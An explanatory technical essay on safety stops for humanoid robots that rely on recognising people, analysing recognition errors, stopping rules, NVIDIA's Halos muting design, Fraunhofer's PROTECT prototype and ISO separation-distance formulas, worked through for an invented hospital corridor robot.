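# Safety stops in humanoid robots that depend on recognising people

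## How a safety stop comes to depend on recognising people

A humanoid robot has roughly the build of a person, with two arms, cameras about where the eyes would be, and either legs or a wheeled base. Its makers want it to work in rooms laid out for people, which usually means among people, and a machine as heavy as an adult can hurt someone by walking into them, hitting them with an arm or falling on them. Industry usually guards against such harm with a protective stop, which triggers automatically, unlike an emergency stop, which a person triggers with a button. On most industrial robots, the device that triggers the protective stop does not need to distinguish a person from a pallet. On a humanoid that moves about freely, it may have to, and then the protection is only as good as the recogniser, the sensors and software that decide whether a person is present and where.

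### Where humanoids work in late 2026

Humanoid robots work mostly in factories and warehouses, and mostly behind barriers. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* gives Chinese shipments of about 18,000 humanoids in 2025 and an expected 62,500 in 2026, for jobs such as loading, handling and sorting. According to *Built for the Real World*, by Agility Robotics, the American company that makes the two-legged robot Digit, every humanoid it has deployed works inside a "workcell", a set of physical barriers that separates the robot from employees. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint describes Agility's robots at an auto-parts factory as working in a Plexiglas cage.

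Some of those barriers are about to come down. In October 2026 South Korea exempted a trial of 20 two-legged robots at four companies from its fencing rules, under extra safety conditions (Capital, *Coreea de Sud dă undă verde roboților umanoizi în fabrici*). Agility plans to give its next Digit robot onboard human detection. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months but says the standards for working without fences are nowhere near ready. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) expects to publish, by mid-2028, its standard on robots that can lose their balance.

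The mishaps that made the news in 2026 happened outside factories. In Xinjiang a robot, presumably a Unitree G1, kicked a small child in the stomach during a martial-arts routine. The child doubled over in pain but had no serious injury, according to local press reports cited in Mandiner's *Botrány a robotbemutatón* (2026). A humanoid in a restaurant danced out of control. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a robot in China that ran into a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and threw sparks. In September another Chinese robot kicked its own developer at a demonstration and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He was unhurt. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) reports this incident and one in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, where a customer pushed a robot and it came towards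 him making kicking movements until staff stepped in.

Makers told the Journal that they know of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. This is some evidence of safety, but it comes from the makers themselves and covers a period when many working humanoids had barriers around them. The mishaps are weak evidence too. Adevărul points out that the Saratov footage doesn't show whether the kicks came from the robot's programming, a contact sensor or somebody at a remote control. We can also infer little from a kick in a rehearsed routine about how well a robot on a delivery round would notice a passer-by.

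### Detection, evaluation, reaction

A protective stop has three parts. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) analyse one such stop in detail in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. At Siemens, they built a 3 by 1.5 metre cell in which a Unitree G1 picks up small cubes and puts them down along a conveyor. The conveyor closes off most of the cell, and a light curtain guards the one open side.

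The light curtain does the detection. It is a row of light beams between a transmitter and a receiver, and its output changes within 11 milliseconds of something breaking a beam. A safety controller, which is an industrial computer, does the evaluation. It reads the signal, issues the demand to stop and blocks any restart until an operator has acknowledged the event. Reaction is everything that follows the demand to stop. On an ordinary machine, two heavy switches called contactors cut the power to the motors. The G1 instead receives a radio message through its onboard software, and its walking controller brings it to a balanced stand, which takes between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds.

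A light curtain does not distinguish a person from anything else that breaks its beam. In the Siemens cell, the robot trips it just as an operator does. The machine may move only while light reaches the receiver, so it stops if a person blocks the light or the transmitter fails.

In a stop that depends on recognising people, a camera and a trained classifier replace the curtain. The camera supplies an image as a grid of numbers. The classifier, a program that its developers have tuned on many labelled pictures, turns the grid into a score for "person". If the score passes a threshold, the classifier reports a human, and a depth sensor or a second camera supplies the position. Samuel Reeves, who runs the safety-controls company Fort Robotics, told the Journal that the robot then receives information that a person is in a certain place and pose, and that this information is trusted enough to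 base a safety decision on.

Stopping on recognition reverses the default of a light curtain, which lets the machine move only while the sensor confirms a clear path. A robot that relies on recognition keeps moving unless its classifier detects a person. If the classifier misses someone, its output is the same as for an empty room.

A light curtain, like a fence, guards a fixed line on the floor. South Korea's rules assumed that robots would work in fixed zones apart from the staff, and Capital explains that this blocks humanoids because they have to walk through shared areas between workstations, taking the hazard with them. A sensor that detects any object could be mounted on the robot itself, but it would stop the robot for a parked bed, a door frame or a wall exactly as it would for a nurse. If its range were long enough to protect the nurse, the robot would hardly get anywhere. Recognition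 lets the robot pass close to furniture and keep its distance from people, but the safeguard then depends on a judgement about what an object is.

### A robot in a hospital corridor

In an invented example, a 60 kg humanoid carrying trays walks along a hospital corridor at 0.5 metres a second and meets 20 people an hour. These figures are assumed but plausible. According to Potter, in *Volvo Says Humanoid Robots Will Work Alongside Line Workers*, the wheeled AEON humanoids that Volvo is training at its plant in Ghent weigh 132 pounds (about 60 kg) and can travel at more than 2 metres a second. Some other humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (91 kg).

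Each of the 20 meetings counts as an encounter, meaning that a person comes close enough for the safeguard to be needed. On average, there is one every three minutes. The robot's kinetic energy at this speed is only ½ × 60 × 0.5² = 7.5 joules, about what a one-kilogram bag of sugar has after falling from a table. But some of the people it meets are patients who are unsteady on their feet, and the robot can fall on them.

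In any encounter, and in all the time between encounters, the recogniser can be right or wrong in two ways.

| | The recogniser reports a human | The recogniser reports nobody |
|---|---|---|
| **A human is there** | Correct stop | Missed detection: the robot carries on towards the person |
| **Nobody is there** | False stop: the robot halts for no one | Correct passage |

A missed detection can injure somebody. A false stop on a wheeled cart is mostly harmless, but it delays deliveries, and a porter who has seen the robot stop for a coat stand five times in a morning starts looking for a way to turn the feature off. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary by Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, the main machinery standard on control systems, requires designers to minimise any motivation to defeat a safety function. Lowering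 a given classifier's detection threshold makes the robot miss fewer people but stop more often for objects such as coat stands.

### When nothing is broken and the answer is still wrong

The corridor robot might fail to report a patient because a camera cable has worked loose. A loose cable is a fault, an abnormal condition that can cause a part to fail. Engineers have handled faults for decades by duplicating the part, cross-checking the two copies, and stopping the machine when their outputs differ.

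Another possible reason is that the patient sits low in a wheelchair under a grey blanket, and the classifier scores the scene just below the threshold. The camera and computer work, and the program runs exactly as written. This is called an insufficiency, a term that comes from road-vehicle safety. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers systems that can behave hazardously even though they have no faults. The causes it gives are an inability to perceive the surroundings correctly and a lack of robustness when sensor input varies, and it adds that these matter particularly for functions that use machine learning.

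The car standard further divides insufficiencies into those of performance and those of specification, and the distinction also applies to the robot in the corridor. If the developers wanted the robot to recognise wheelchair users and it does so badly, its performance is insufficient. If nobody thought to include wheelchair users in what the robot should recognise, its specification is insufficient. Either weakness can have no effect until a particular situation, which the standard calls a triggering condition, exposes it.

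ISO concedes that one could read an insufficiency as a systematic fault, but treats it separately because the remedies differ. That seems right for a recogniser. Two identical cameras feeding two identical classifiers will catch a loose cable on one camera, because only one image disappears, but both classifiers will probably overlook a patient under a blanket.

### What the machine does when something has gone wrong

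A safe state is one in which the remaining risk is acceptable. Authors are inconsistent in the terms they use for whether a machine has to reach a safe state and how it does so. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found this when they compared definitions across car engineering and neighbouring fields in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*.

A fail-safe machine responds to a failure by giving up its task and going to a safe state. If the corridor robot loses a camera, stops and stays where it is with its tray, it would be fail-safe with respect to that failure, provided that standing there is safe.

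A fail-operational machine keeps working after a fault. Stolte and colleagues reserve the term for systems that still deliver full performance, and call anything less "fail-degraded". Kopetz, writing on real-time computer systems, requires only a minimal level of service. His looser definition fits a walking robot better, because after a failure the robot must maintain the functions needed for safety, such as balance, if necessary in reduced form, but doesn't need to keep carrying a tray.

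A safe state is fail-passive if it persists without power or computation. A welding arm with its brakes on, for example, stays put through a power cut. A two-legged robot on its feet is not fail-passive, because cutting the power makes it fall.

When a machine cannot safely be switched off, engineers call the least dangerous state it can still reach a minimum risk condition. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) use the term for the stable posture to which a humanoid's fallback controller brings it. Stolte and colleagues note that the risk in a minimum risk condition may still be unacceptable.

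A fail-safe response starts only after a failure is detected. When a robot misses a person because of an insufficiency in its recognition system, and every component is working, there is no failure to detect. A robot that stops safely when a camera breaks can therefore still walk into a patient under a blanket.

Stops also differ in what happens to the power. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page from a robot maker's manual, lists the types that the electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines:

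- Category 0: the power goes off immediately, and that is what stops the robot.
- Category 1: the robot comes to a controlled stop, and the power goes off once it stands still.
- Category 2: the robot comes to a controlled stop and the power stays on.

Humanoids are hard to fit into this scheme. An earlier design of Agility Robotics' Digit would fall if it lost contact with its external safety controller, and Agility later added a category 1 stop. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their G1's balanced halt to category 1 as well, but leave open whether and when the power goes off. The halt looks closer to category 2, because the robot needs power to remain standing.

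### Performance levels

In machinery, the reliability required of a safety function is expressed as a performance level (PL), a grade from a to e. ISO 13849-1 (ISO, 2023) defines it as the ability of the safety-related parts of a control system to perform a safety function under foreseeable conditions. The greater the risk the function has to remove, the higher the level it needs. Each level corresponds to a band of dangerous failures per hour, abbreviated PFH_D. (The 2023 edition drops the D and uses "average frequency" instead of "probability", with no technical change.) The bands below are from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, and the last column gives the reciprocal of each figure.

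| Level | PFH_D | One dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to about 330,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours |

A million hours is about 114 years, so even the weak end of PL d is demanding.

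The grade applies to the whole chain, from sensor to standstill, and the usual method is to add up the dangerous failure rates of its parts. Ding and colleagues do this for a conventional emergency stop, using a Siemens reference design. The rates per hour are 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ for detection, 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ for evaluation and 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ for the contactors. The total, about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹, comfortably meets PL e. In their humanoid, the last part of the chain depends on balancing software, and nobody has established how often that software fails dangerously, so the complete chain has no grade.

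A recogniser creates a similar gap at the start of the chain. The standard's examples come mainly from stationary factory machines, and according to DGUV its software section contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. PFH_D describes how often the parts fail, not how often working parts give a wrong answer. A camera and computer could still reach the figure for PL d while the classifier running on them missed one person in a hundred. At the corridor robot's assumed 20 encounters an hour, that would be an average of one missed detection every five hours.

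## Deciding what the recogniser is allowed to decide

The harm a missed detection can do depends on what the robot does when the recogniser reports nothing. The robot in the hospital corridor could keep walking, or it could stand still until it has positive evidence that the way is clear. Designers have to decide this before they choose a camera or a classifier, because it determines which of the recogniser's errors can injure someone.

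### Four rules

There are four basic rules, and a real robot may combine several of them.

- Stop for any object. The robot halts for whatever is in its way, so nothing has to recognise a person.
- Stop for a recognised human. The robot moves by default, and only a report of a human stops it.
- Move only if the area is confirmed clear of people. The robot stands still by default, and a report that nobody is there lets it move.
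- Relax a limit for a recognised class. The robot keeps its distance from everything, or moves slowly near everything, except for things it has identified as harmless or able to look after themselves, such as another robot or a trained worker.

The recogniser can report a human or a non-human object, return a score too close to its threshold to trust, or send no signal, for example because a camera has failed. In the table, "danger" marks the cells where a wrong or missing reading can let the robot hit somebody.

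| Rule | Human | Object | Uncertain | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for any object | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop, if the sensor works like a light curtain; otherwise move (**danger**) |
| Stop for a recognised human | Stop | Move (**danger**) | Move (**danger**) | Move (**danger**) |
| Move only if confirmed clear of people | Stop | Move (**danger**) | Stop | Stop |
| Relax a limit for a recognised class | Keep the limit, or relax it for a "trained worker" (**danger**) | Relax the limit if the object is in the class (**danger**) | Keep the limit | Keep the limit |

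Stopping for any object suits a humanoid badly, even though it looks best in the table. eWeek's *Nvidia’s New ‘Halos’ System Aims to Make Robots Safer Around Humans* points out that humanoids can't avoid all contact, because their work is to touch things, lift them and hand them to people. A robot that stops for every object can't pick up a tray unless the tray is exempt, and exempting it requires a system that can recognise it.

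Stopping only when the robot recognises a human has the most dangerous outcomes, because the robot keeps walking if the recogniser misclassifies a patient, gives an uncertain result or loses its camera. The rule also interferes with handovers. A robot has to come close to a nurse to give her a tray, so it needs a slow approach as well as a stop.

A robot that waits for confirmation that the way is clear handles doubt and lost signals properly, but a wrong report of "clear" sets it moving towards anyone who is there. A light curtain gives physical evidence that the way is clear, whereas a classifier's report of "clear" means only that it did not find a person. A design can therefore formally require confirmation but in practice stop only when it recognises someone.

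### Nvidia's forklift in the trailer

The Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint, which the American chip maker NVIDIA released in 2026, shows how this happens. It is reference software for other companies to adapt, and "outside-in" means that the cameras are mounted in the building instead of on the machine. Its main example is a driverless forklift, but a second example uses Agility's humanoid, Digit. Agility is also building Digit's human detection on the underlying Halos hardware and software.

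When a forklift enters a trailer to load it, its onboard sensors mistake the cargo and the trailer walls for obstacles, so the forklift slows sharply or stops. NVIDIA's solution is muting, which means temporarily switching off a protective function because a system judges the area clear of people. The forklift then returns to its normal speed, and cameras in the building detect anyone who comes near.

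Software first finds and tracks people and forklifts in the camera images. It reports an event when one of them enters a marked zone around the loading area or crosses a virtual line, called a tripwire, at the entrance of the trailer. NVIDIA's *Getting Started* explains that tripwires let the system infer who is present in places the cameras see poorly or not at all. Another program merges the events from different cameras and discards any that arrive late. A decision program then mutes or restores the forklift's onboard protection.

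NVIDIA's *Integration Guide* gives the exact rule. The decision program tracks whether the forklift is in the trailer, how many people are in the trailer, and whether anyone is in the restricted zone. It adds one to the count when a person crosses the tripwire going in and subtracts one when a person crosses it going out. The program mutes the protection when the forklift is inside, the count is zero and the zone is empty, and restores it otherwise.

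Suppose a worker walks through the zone and into the trailer while the forklift is inside, and the cameras miss him. No event reaches the decision program, so the count stays at zero, the zone still registers as empty, and the onboard sensors stay muted. Those sensors would have stopped the forklift for him just as they stop it for a wall, so the cameras' failure to detect him removes both protections.

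The error also lasts, because if the cameras miss the moment a person crosses a tripwire, he remains uncounted for as long as he is inside. Similarly, if two workers walk in close together and the software counts only one, the count returns to zero when the first leaves, while the other is still in the trailer.

Suppose the building's cameras miss one person in 100, the forklift's own sensors miss one in 1,000, and the two miss people independently. If either system can stop the forklift, it drives at someone only when both miss them, which happens for one person in 100,000. If the forklift's own sensors are muted while it is in the trailer, only the cameras can stop it, and the figure rises to one in 100. That is a thousand times the rate with both systems and ten times the rate with the forklift's sensors alone.

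The cameras can detect the worker either in the zone or at the tripwire, and according to NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety*, they also watch the interior of the trailer. But if the same software analyses all these views and misses a worker in the zone because of their clothing or posture, it will probably miss them again at the tripwire.

### When the images become unreliable

The blueprint includes a monitor that checks the camera images. During installation it learns what a healthy picture from each camera looks like, and later raises an alert if, for example, the lens fogs up, something blocks the view or the video stream stops. NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* adds that the monitor treats every camera as unreliable at start-up until it has received a run of healthy frames, which is the right default. NVIDIA says that when a light goes out or steam covers a lens, the alert makes the decision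 program reactivate the forklift's onboard protection.

The monitor only detects poor-quality images. It would not flag a sharp, well-lit image of a worker crouching behind a pallet, even if the classifier had missed the worker.

NVIDIA's developer guide is also less reassuring than the announcement about what happens if only one camera fails. The decision program has to discard events from any camera that the monitor has flagged. The guide lists the failure of all sensors among the faults that force the forklift into a lasting safe state, but it doesn't list the failure of one. If the fogged camera covers the tripwire, discarding its events could leave the count at zero while people walk in. Anyone adapting the design should make sure that a single bad camera ends the muting.

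A newer monitor checks the perception software instead of the pictures, but it has a worse default. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* say that when this monitor finds the software unreliable, the decision program ignores the software's events but doesn't command a safe state. A muting command given just before could therefore stay in force unless some other check ends it. NVIDIA labels the monitor a preview and says that developers must not use it to trigger a safe state. The whole blueprint is still in early access, and some of its features are unfit for production. NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* adds that the trailer example is designed for one forklift, and that if a second is in the area, the software may not reliably match its commands to the right machine.

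TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, has inspected the trailer example as a safety concept. The inspection counts in favour of the logic, but it doesn't show how often the cameras would miss a worker on a real loading dock.

In the Digit example, cameras measure the distance between the robot and a person. The robot operates normally beyond 2 metres, slows down between 1 and 2 metres, and makes an emergency stop within 1 metre. These distance rules apply only if the software has labelled one of the two as a person and the other as a Digit.

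The program that receives the commands checks for them in windows of a tenth of a second, and if a window is empty, it continues the previous action. This is safe if that action was a stop, but not if it was "normal operation". By default, the decision program goes to a safe state after missing ten connection signals, which normally arrive every two seconds, so the connection can be broken for about 20 seconds before this happens. The corridor robot would walk 10 metres in that time at its assumed speed of 0.5 metres a second. A separate timeout on outdated decisions may trigger earlier.

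The sample code in the guide has another flaw. Events arrive in batches, and each event in a batch overwrites the command set by the one before it. If a batch starts with a person at 80 centimetres and ends with a safe reading, the robot gets the command for normal operation. The text beside the code warns developers about this.

### Zones that treat people and machines differently

*PROTECT*, from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS), describes a prototype that relaxes a robot arm's speed limits for objects recognised as driverless carts. The arm works among people and carts in a production cell with three zones. It runs at full speed when a person is in the outer zone, slows down when one is in the middle zone and stops when one is in the inner zone. Carts don't affect its speed in any zone, so it doesn't lose time when one delivers parts. *Person and Object Detection*,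 also from Fraunhofer IKS, describes a more flexible version that recalculates the zones in real time from distance, movement and whether the approaching thing is a human or a machine.

The software may mistake a person for a cart, or a cart may hide a person walking behind it. PROTECT therefore adds conventional, non-AI motion detection, meant to catch people who are hidden or who look unfamiliar, for instance because they are wearing protective gear. This is a sensible backup because anything that moves can trigger it. However, the arm can keep its speed around carts only if the system ignores their motion, so a person close beside a cart may still go unnoticed. Motion detection also can't detect someone who has collapsed and is lying still.

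PROTECT still has a safer starting point than NVIDIA's trailer, where failing to find a person is enough to remove protection. In the production cell, a moving object that the software can't identify should still set off the motion detector.

In the hospital corridor, the obvious candidates for relaxed limits are other delivery robots and trained staff. Relaxing the limits for robots seems reasonable, as long as the recogniser rarely mistakes a person for a robot. The case is weaker for staff. A nurse who has worked with the robot for months knows how it moves, but she may have her back to it, and a collision hurts her as much as anyone else. The recogniser would also have to tell her from a visitor, presumably by her uniform, which is a much finer distinction than between a person and a cart.

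### What counts as a human

Every stopping rule except one that stops the robot for any object needs a definition of "human". For a protective stop, a workable definition is any living person, or any part of one, that the robot could hit, crush or fall on, whatever the person's size, posture, clothing or state of health. A developer who writes "pedestrian" or "worker" in the specification leaves some people out, which is an insufficiency of specification that a better classifier won't fix.

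| Case | Human? | Why it is difficult | If the robot gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hand at the edge of the image | Yes | Most of the body is out of view | It hits an arm, or a person coming round a door |
| A person on the floor | Yes | The outline is unlike that of someone standing, and bedding may cover it | It walks into or falls on someone who can't get away |
| A child | Yes | Smaller and lower than an adult | It hits a child |
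| A person in a costume | Yes | The face and outline are hidden | It hits the wearer |
| A mannequin | No | It has a human shape and size | It stops for nobody |
| A poster of a person | No | The picture really does show a person | It stops for nobody |
| Another humanoid | No | It has a human outline and moves | Both robots stop and block the corridor |

According to Fraunhofer IKS, conventional person detectors often fail in cases such as unusual poses, partly hidden bodies and unknown objects. To address this, the institute combines several methods, including one that detects individual body parts and could pick up a hand at the edge of the image.

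The first four cases belong in the definition no matter how hard they are to detect. Hospitals have more of them than most workplaces because patients fall, children visit, and staff wear gowns, masks and visors that hide much of the body.

The last three are outside the definition, but the robot may still need to stop for them. The list of things that trigger a stop should be longer than the list of people the safeguard must protect. It can include a resuscitation dummy on a trolley without implying that the dummy is human. Stopping for the dummy delays the robot by a few seconds, but the developers don't have to teach the classifier to tell a dummy from an unconscious patient.

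Designers who want the robot to ignore a poster of a person could add an exception for any human figure that a depth sensor shows to be flat against a wall, but the robot might then also ignore a patient leaning against the wall to rest. An exception for that one poster, at its location on the map, is safer, though the robot could still miss a patient who stops in front of the poster.

Another humanoid is the one case where an exemption from the safety stop has real value. If two robots meet in a corridor and each treats the other as a person, both stop and nothing prompts either to start again. NVIDIA's software can label people, Digit robots and a Fourier humanoid separately, so a designer can write different rules for each. But a label based on appearance is weak grounds for removing a protection from something shaped like a person. It would be better for the other robot to identify itself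 and report its position by radio, and for the exemption to apply only if the first robot detects a figure at that position with no person nearby.

### A sound rule with a narrow definition

In Isaac Asimov's novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), a narrow definition of "human" defeats a sound rule. Asimov's First Law says that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The robot builders on the planet Solaria keep this law but count only people who speak with a Solarian accent as human, so their robots can attack anyone else without breaking it. In an earlier Asimov story, a robot's master persuades it that an unusually short man isn't human.

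These are novels and prove nothing about real machines, but real robots can fail in the same way. The rule "stop for every human" doesn't protect anyone the recogniser fails to classify as human, yet it will appear to work in tests that include only people it recognises. The Solarians narrow the definition of a human on purpose, but a developer can do it by accident, by collecting training pictures only of standing adults in work clothes, or by telling the software to ignore anything under 1.2 metres tall because it kept stopping for waste bins. The height limit repeats the short man's problem, and in a hospital it excludes children and many wheelchair users.

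Accent is a poor test of whom the robot should protect because it has no bearing on whether a person can be hurt. The same is true of uniforms, badges and upright posture, although all of these features can be useful evidence that a person is there. A designer can safely let any of them add someone to the protected group, but it is unsafe to exclude someone because one is missing.

### Counting doubtful objects as human

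The robot should therefore treat an object as human until it has good evidence to the contrary, since a late delivery does far less harm than a broken hip.

With a few more assumed figures, we can estimate how often the corridor robot would stop unnecessarily if it treated every uncertain result as a person. Suppose it passes 120 objects an hour, such as beds, trolleys and coat stands, and its recogniser gives an uncertain result for one in 20 of them. The robot would then make 6 false stops an hour and, at 10 seconds each, lose one minute. Suppose also that it would otherwise miss one person in 100, as before, and that the recogniser gives an uncertain result for half of the people it misses. With 20 encounters an hour, missed detections would fall from one every 5 hours to one every 10, so the robot would make 60 false stops for each missed detection it avoids.

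That seems a good trade when the robot could knock over a frail patient it fails to detect. But caution over doubtful readings doesn't protect the other half of the missed people, because the recogniser is confidently wrong about them. The porter may also turn the feature off because of the 6 false stops an hour, which would leave the patients with no safeguard.

Ten seconds is also optimistic for anything that doesn't move. A person usually walks on or steps aside, while a coat stand will still be there when the robot looks again. The robot therefore needs an alternative to waiting, such as looking from a different angle, passing slowly with as much room as the corridor allows, or calling a member of staff. If it used the distances from NVIDIA's Digit example, it would slow down for a doubtful object 1.5 metres away, as it would for a person, and stop only if it couldn't pass without coming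 within a metre.

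## Setting the distance, time and error rate it must meet

A stop that begins at one metre comes too late for a person walking towards the corridor robot. If the person walks at 1.6 metres a second, and the robot needs 0.2 seconds to recognise them and 1.0 second to stop (the slow end of what Ding and colleagues measured on their G1), the two collide after about half a second, while the robot is still moving. Slowing the robot beforehand barely helps, because the person covers most of the distance between them.

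Designers have to work out the separation distance, which is how far away the robot must detect a person to stop before contact. This distance also determines what the recogniser has to achieve, because detecting someone too late is as bad as missing them.

### The formula for a fixed machine

For a machine that stays in one place, the usual formula comes from the standard ISO 13855:

S = K × T + C

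- S is the separation distance, measured from the edge of the sensor's detection zone to the hazard.
- K is the speed at which a person approaches. The standard sets it at 1.6 metres a second for someone walking and 2.0 for a reaching hand or arm.
- T is the time from the sensor's response until the danger is over, so it includes detection, evaluation and reaction.
- C is how far part of a body can get past the sensor before the sensor responds. For a light curtain it is 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object that the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects a 30-millimetre object has a C of 128 millimetres.

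In the Siemens cell, T is about 1.1 seconds in the worst case, nearly all of it the time the robot takes to come to a balanced stand. K × T is then 1.76 metres, which is more than the cell's shorter side. The robot can also walk towards the curtain while a person walks in. The formula doesn't include this movement, so Ding and colleagues restrict where the robot may go and how fast.

The formula has since changed slightly. The current edition of the standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), replaces C with a "reaching distance", D_DS. Pilz, a maker of safety controls, gives the full formula in its guide *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* as S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z, where Z allows for things such as measurement error and weakening brakes. Anyone who measures T has to use the longest of ten measurements.

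### When the robot moves too

A different formula covers robots that move while people approach them. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, give it as:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

The table applies it to the corridor robot, using the assumed times above and the robot's assumed speed of 0.5 metres a second.

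| Term | Meaning | Corridor robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | Distance the person walks until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.2 + 1.0) = 1.92 m |
| Sr | Distance the robot travels before it starts to brake | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 m |
| Ss | Distance the robot travels while braking | ½ × 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.25 m |
| C | Distance a body part can enter the sensor's field undetected | Not yet included |
| Zd | Error in the person's measured position | Not yet included |
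| Zr | Error in the robot's own position | Not yet included |
| Sp | Separation distance | 2.27 m before allowances |

The ½ in the braking term assumes that the robot slows down at a constant rate. ISO 13855 now has its own formula for moving hazards, with a single term for the machine's movement. With the corridor robot's figures, that term is 0.35 metres, the same as Sr and Ss together, so the two standards agree in this case.

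At 2.27 metres, the robot would stop for almost everyone it passes in a corridor. If each of the 20 encounters an hour delays it by 10 seconds, it loses a little over three minutes an hour, which is acceptable.

The person's movement accounts for 85% of the distance, so the assumed walking speed matters more than anything about the robot. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) reports a robot-arm experiment that assumed a top human speed of 0.8 metres a second, based on the size of the workspace. The person's share of the distance was then 0.18 metres, compared with 0.46 metres at the standard 2.0 metres a second for a reaching hand. The lower speed may suit people working calmly beside an arm, but a hospital has no grounds for assuming that its staff walk at half the standard walking speed.

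People may well move faster than the walking speed ISO 13855 assumes. The standard leaves out running, jumping and falling, and covers only people aged 14 and over. For a nurse running to an emergency at an assumed 3 metres a second, the corridor robot would need a separation distance of 3.95 metres. A patient who trips beside the robot may hit it before it can react.

### Which standard covers the corridor robot

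The formula for moving robots first appeared in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) explains that it is now binding, in Annex L of ISO 10218-2, the standard on industrial robot applications. But that standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes healthcare, service robots that the public can reach, and hazards from the movement of a mobile platform. At least one of these exclusions applies to the corridor robot, and probably more. The standard also still refers to the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, so a designer who follows its references exactly will use the older formula.

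ISO 13482, on service robots in homes and businesses, is a closer match, though it does not cover medical uses. Delivering trays is probably not a medical use, but a developer should get that confirmed. A new edition, ISO's *Robotics*, was still awaiting formal approval in June 2026. For now, the corridor robot's designers would borrow the industrial formula. The physics behind it applies equally in a hospital, but the walking speeds it assumes may not.

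### What extra time and measurement error cost

The robot and the person approach each other at 2.1 metres a second, so each extra 0.1 seconds spent confirming a detection adds 0.21 metres to the separation distance. If the developers allow the recogniser 0.5 seconds instead of 0.2 to confirm a detection, the robot needs a separation distance of 2.9 metres.

Bricher and Müller timed four kinds of recognition software on a real robot arm and measured how far the software's position estimates were from a motion-capture system's. The last column shows the result of putting their figures into the corridor robot's formula, counting only the error in depth, meaning distance from the camera.

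| What the software produces | Longest delay | Depth error | Distance the corridor robot would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A box around the person | 0.37 s | 0.40 m | 3.03 m |
| The person's outline | 0.56 s | 0.33 m | 3.36 m |
| The positions of joints | 0.31 s | 0.21 m | 2.70 m |
| The outline of each body part | 0.81 s | 0.15 m | 3.71 m |

The most precise method needs the most room, a metre more than the fastest, because it is so slow. Choosing it for its accuracy would therefore make the robot's task harder.

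These distances are somewhat pessimistic, because the delays include the time the arm took to slow down, which the corridor robot's stopping time already covers, and because newer computers would run the software faster.

The error figures, however, could be too low. Bricher and Müller added the standard deviation to the average error. If errors follow a bell curve, about one measurement in six will exceed that limit, which is far too often for a safety allowance. They also found that the depth error for some body parts exceeded half a metre when the person was 6 metres from the camera.

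Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025), in *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration*, assume in their model that current human tracking is uncertain by only a few centimetres. Bricher and Müller took measurements instead, so a designer without data from the actual robot should plan for tens of centimetres. Faroni and colleagues also observe that many real installations use fixed zones or simple yes-or-no detection instead of continually recalculating the distance. This is simpler to check, but a fixed zone has to be large enough for the robot's highest speed and slowest stop.

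### A corner that a perfect recogniser can't solve

Suppose the corridor has a corner where the robot can see only 1.5 metres ahead. A person comes round the corner at 1.6 metres a second, and the recogniser detects them in 0.2 seconds, as planned. The robot needs 2.27 metres but has only 1.5. If the person doesn't react, the two collide after about 0.75 seconds, while the robot is still moving at roughly 0.2 metres a second.

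Even a recogniser that was never wrong and took no time would not prevent this. The robot would still need a distance of 1.85 metres, because the person covers 1.6 metres during the stop and the robot covers another 0.25.

The robot has to arrive at the corner more slowly. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the formula in reverse, so that it yields the highest permitted speed for a given distance:

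v = √(v_h² + (a × T_r)² + 2a × (d − C)) − a × T_r − v_h

Here v_h is the person's speed, a is the robot's deceleration, T_r is its reaction time, d is the distance to the person and C is the smallest gap that must remain. The corridor robot slows by 0.5 metres a second in one second, so a is 0.5 metres a second squared. If it can see 1.5 metres ahead and C is zero, it can take the corner at up to 0.32 metres a second. If C is 0.25 metres, the gap Parma and colleagues use, the limit falls to 0.25 metres a second.

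Slowing the robot works only if it also shortens the time the robot takes to stop. It usually does for a wheeled robot, but a walking robot may have to finish its step first, whatever its speed. If its stop always takes a full second, the person covers 1.6 metres in that time, and no walking speed is low enough for the robot. It then needs outside help, such as a camera with a view round the corner, or protection that makes contact tolerable.

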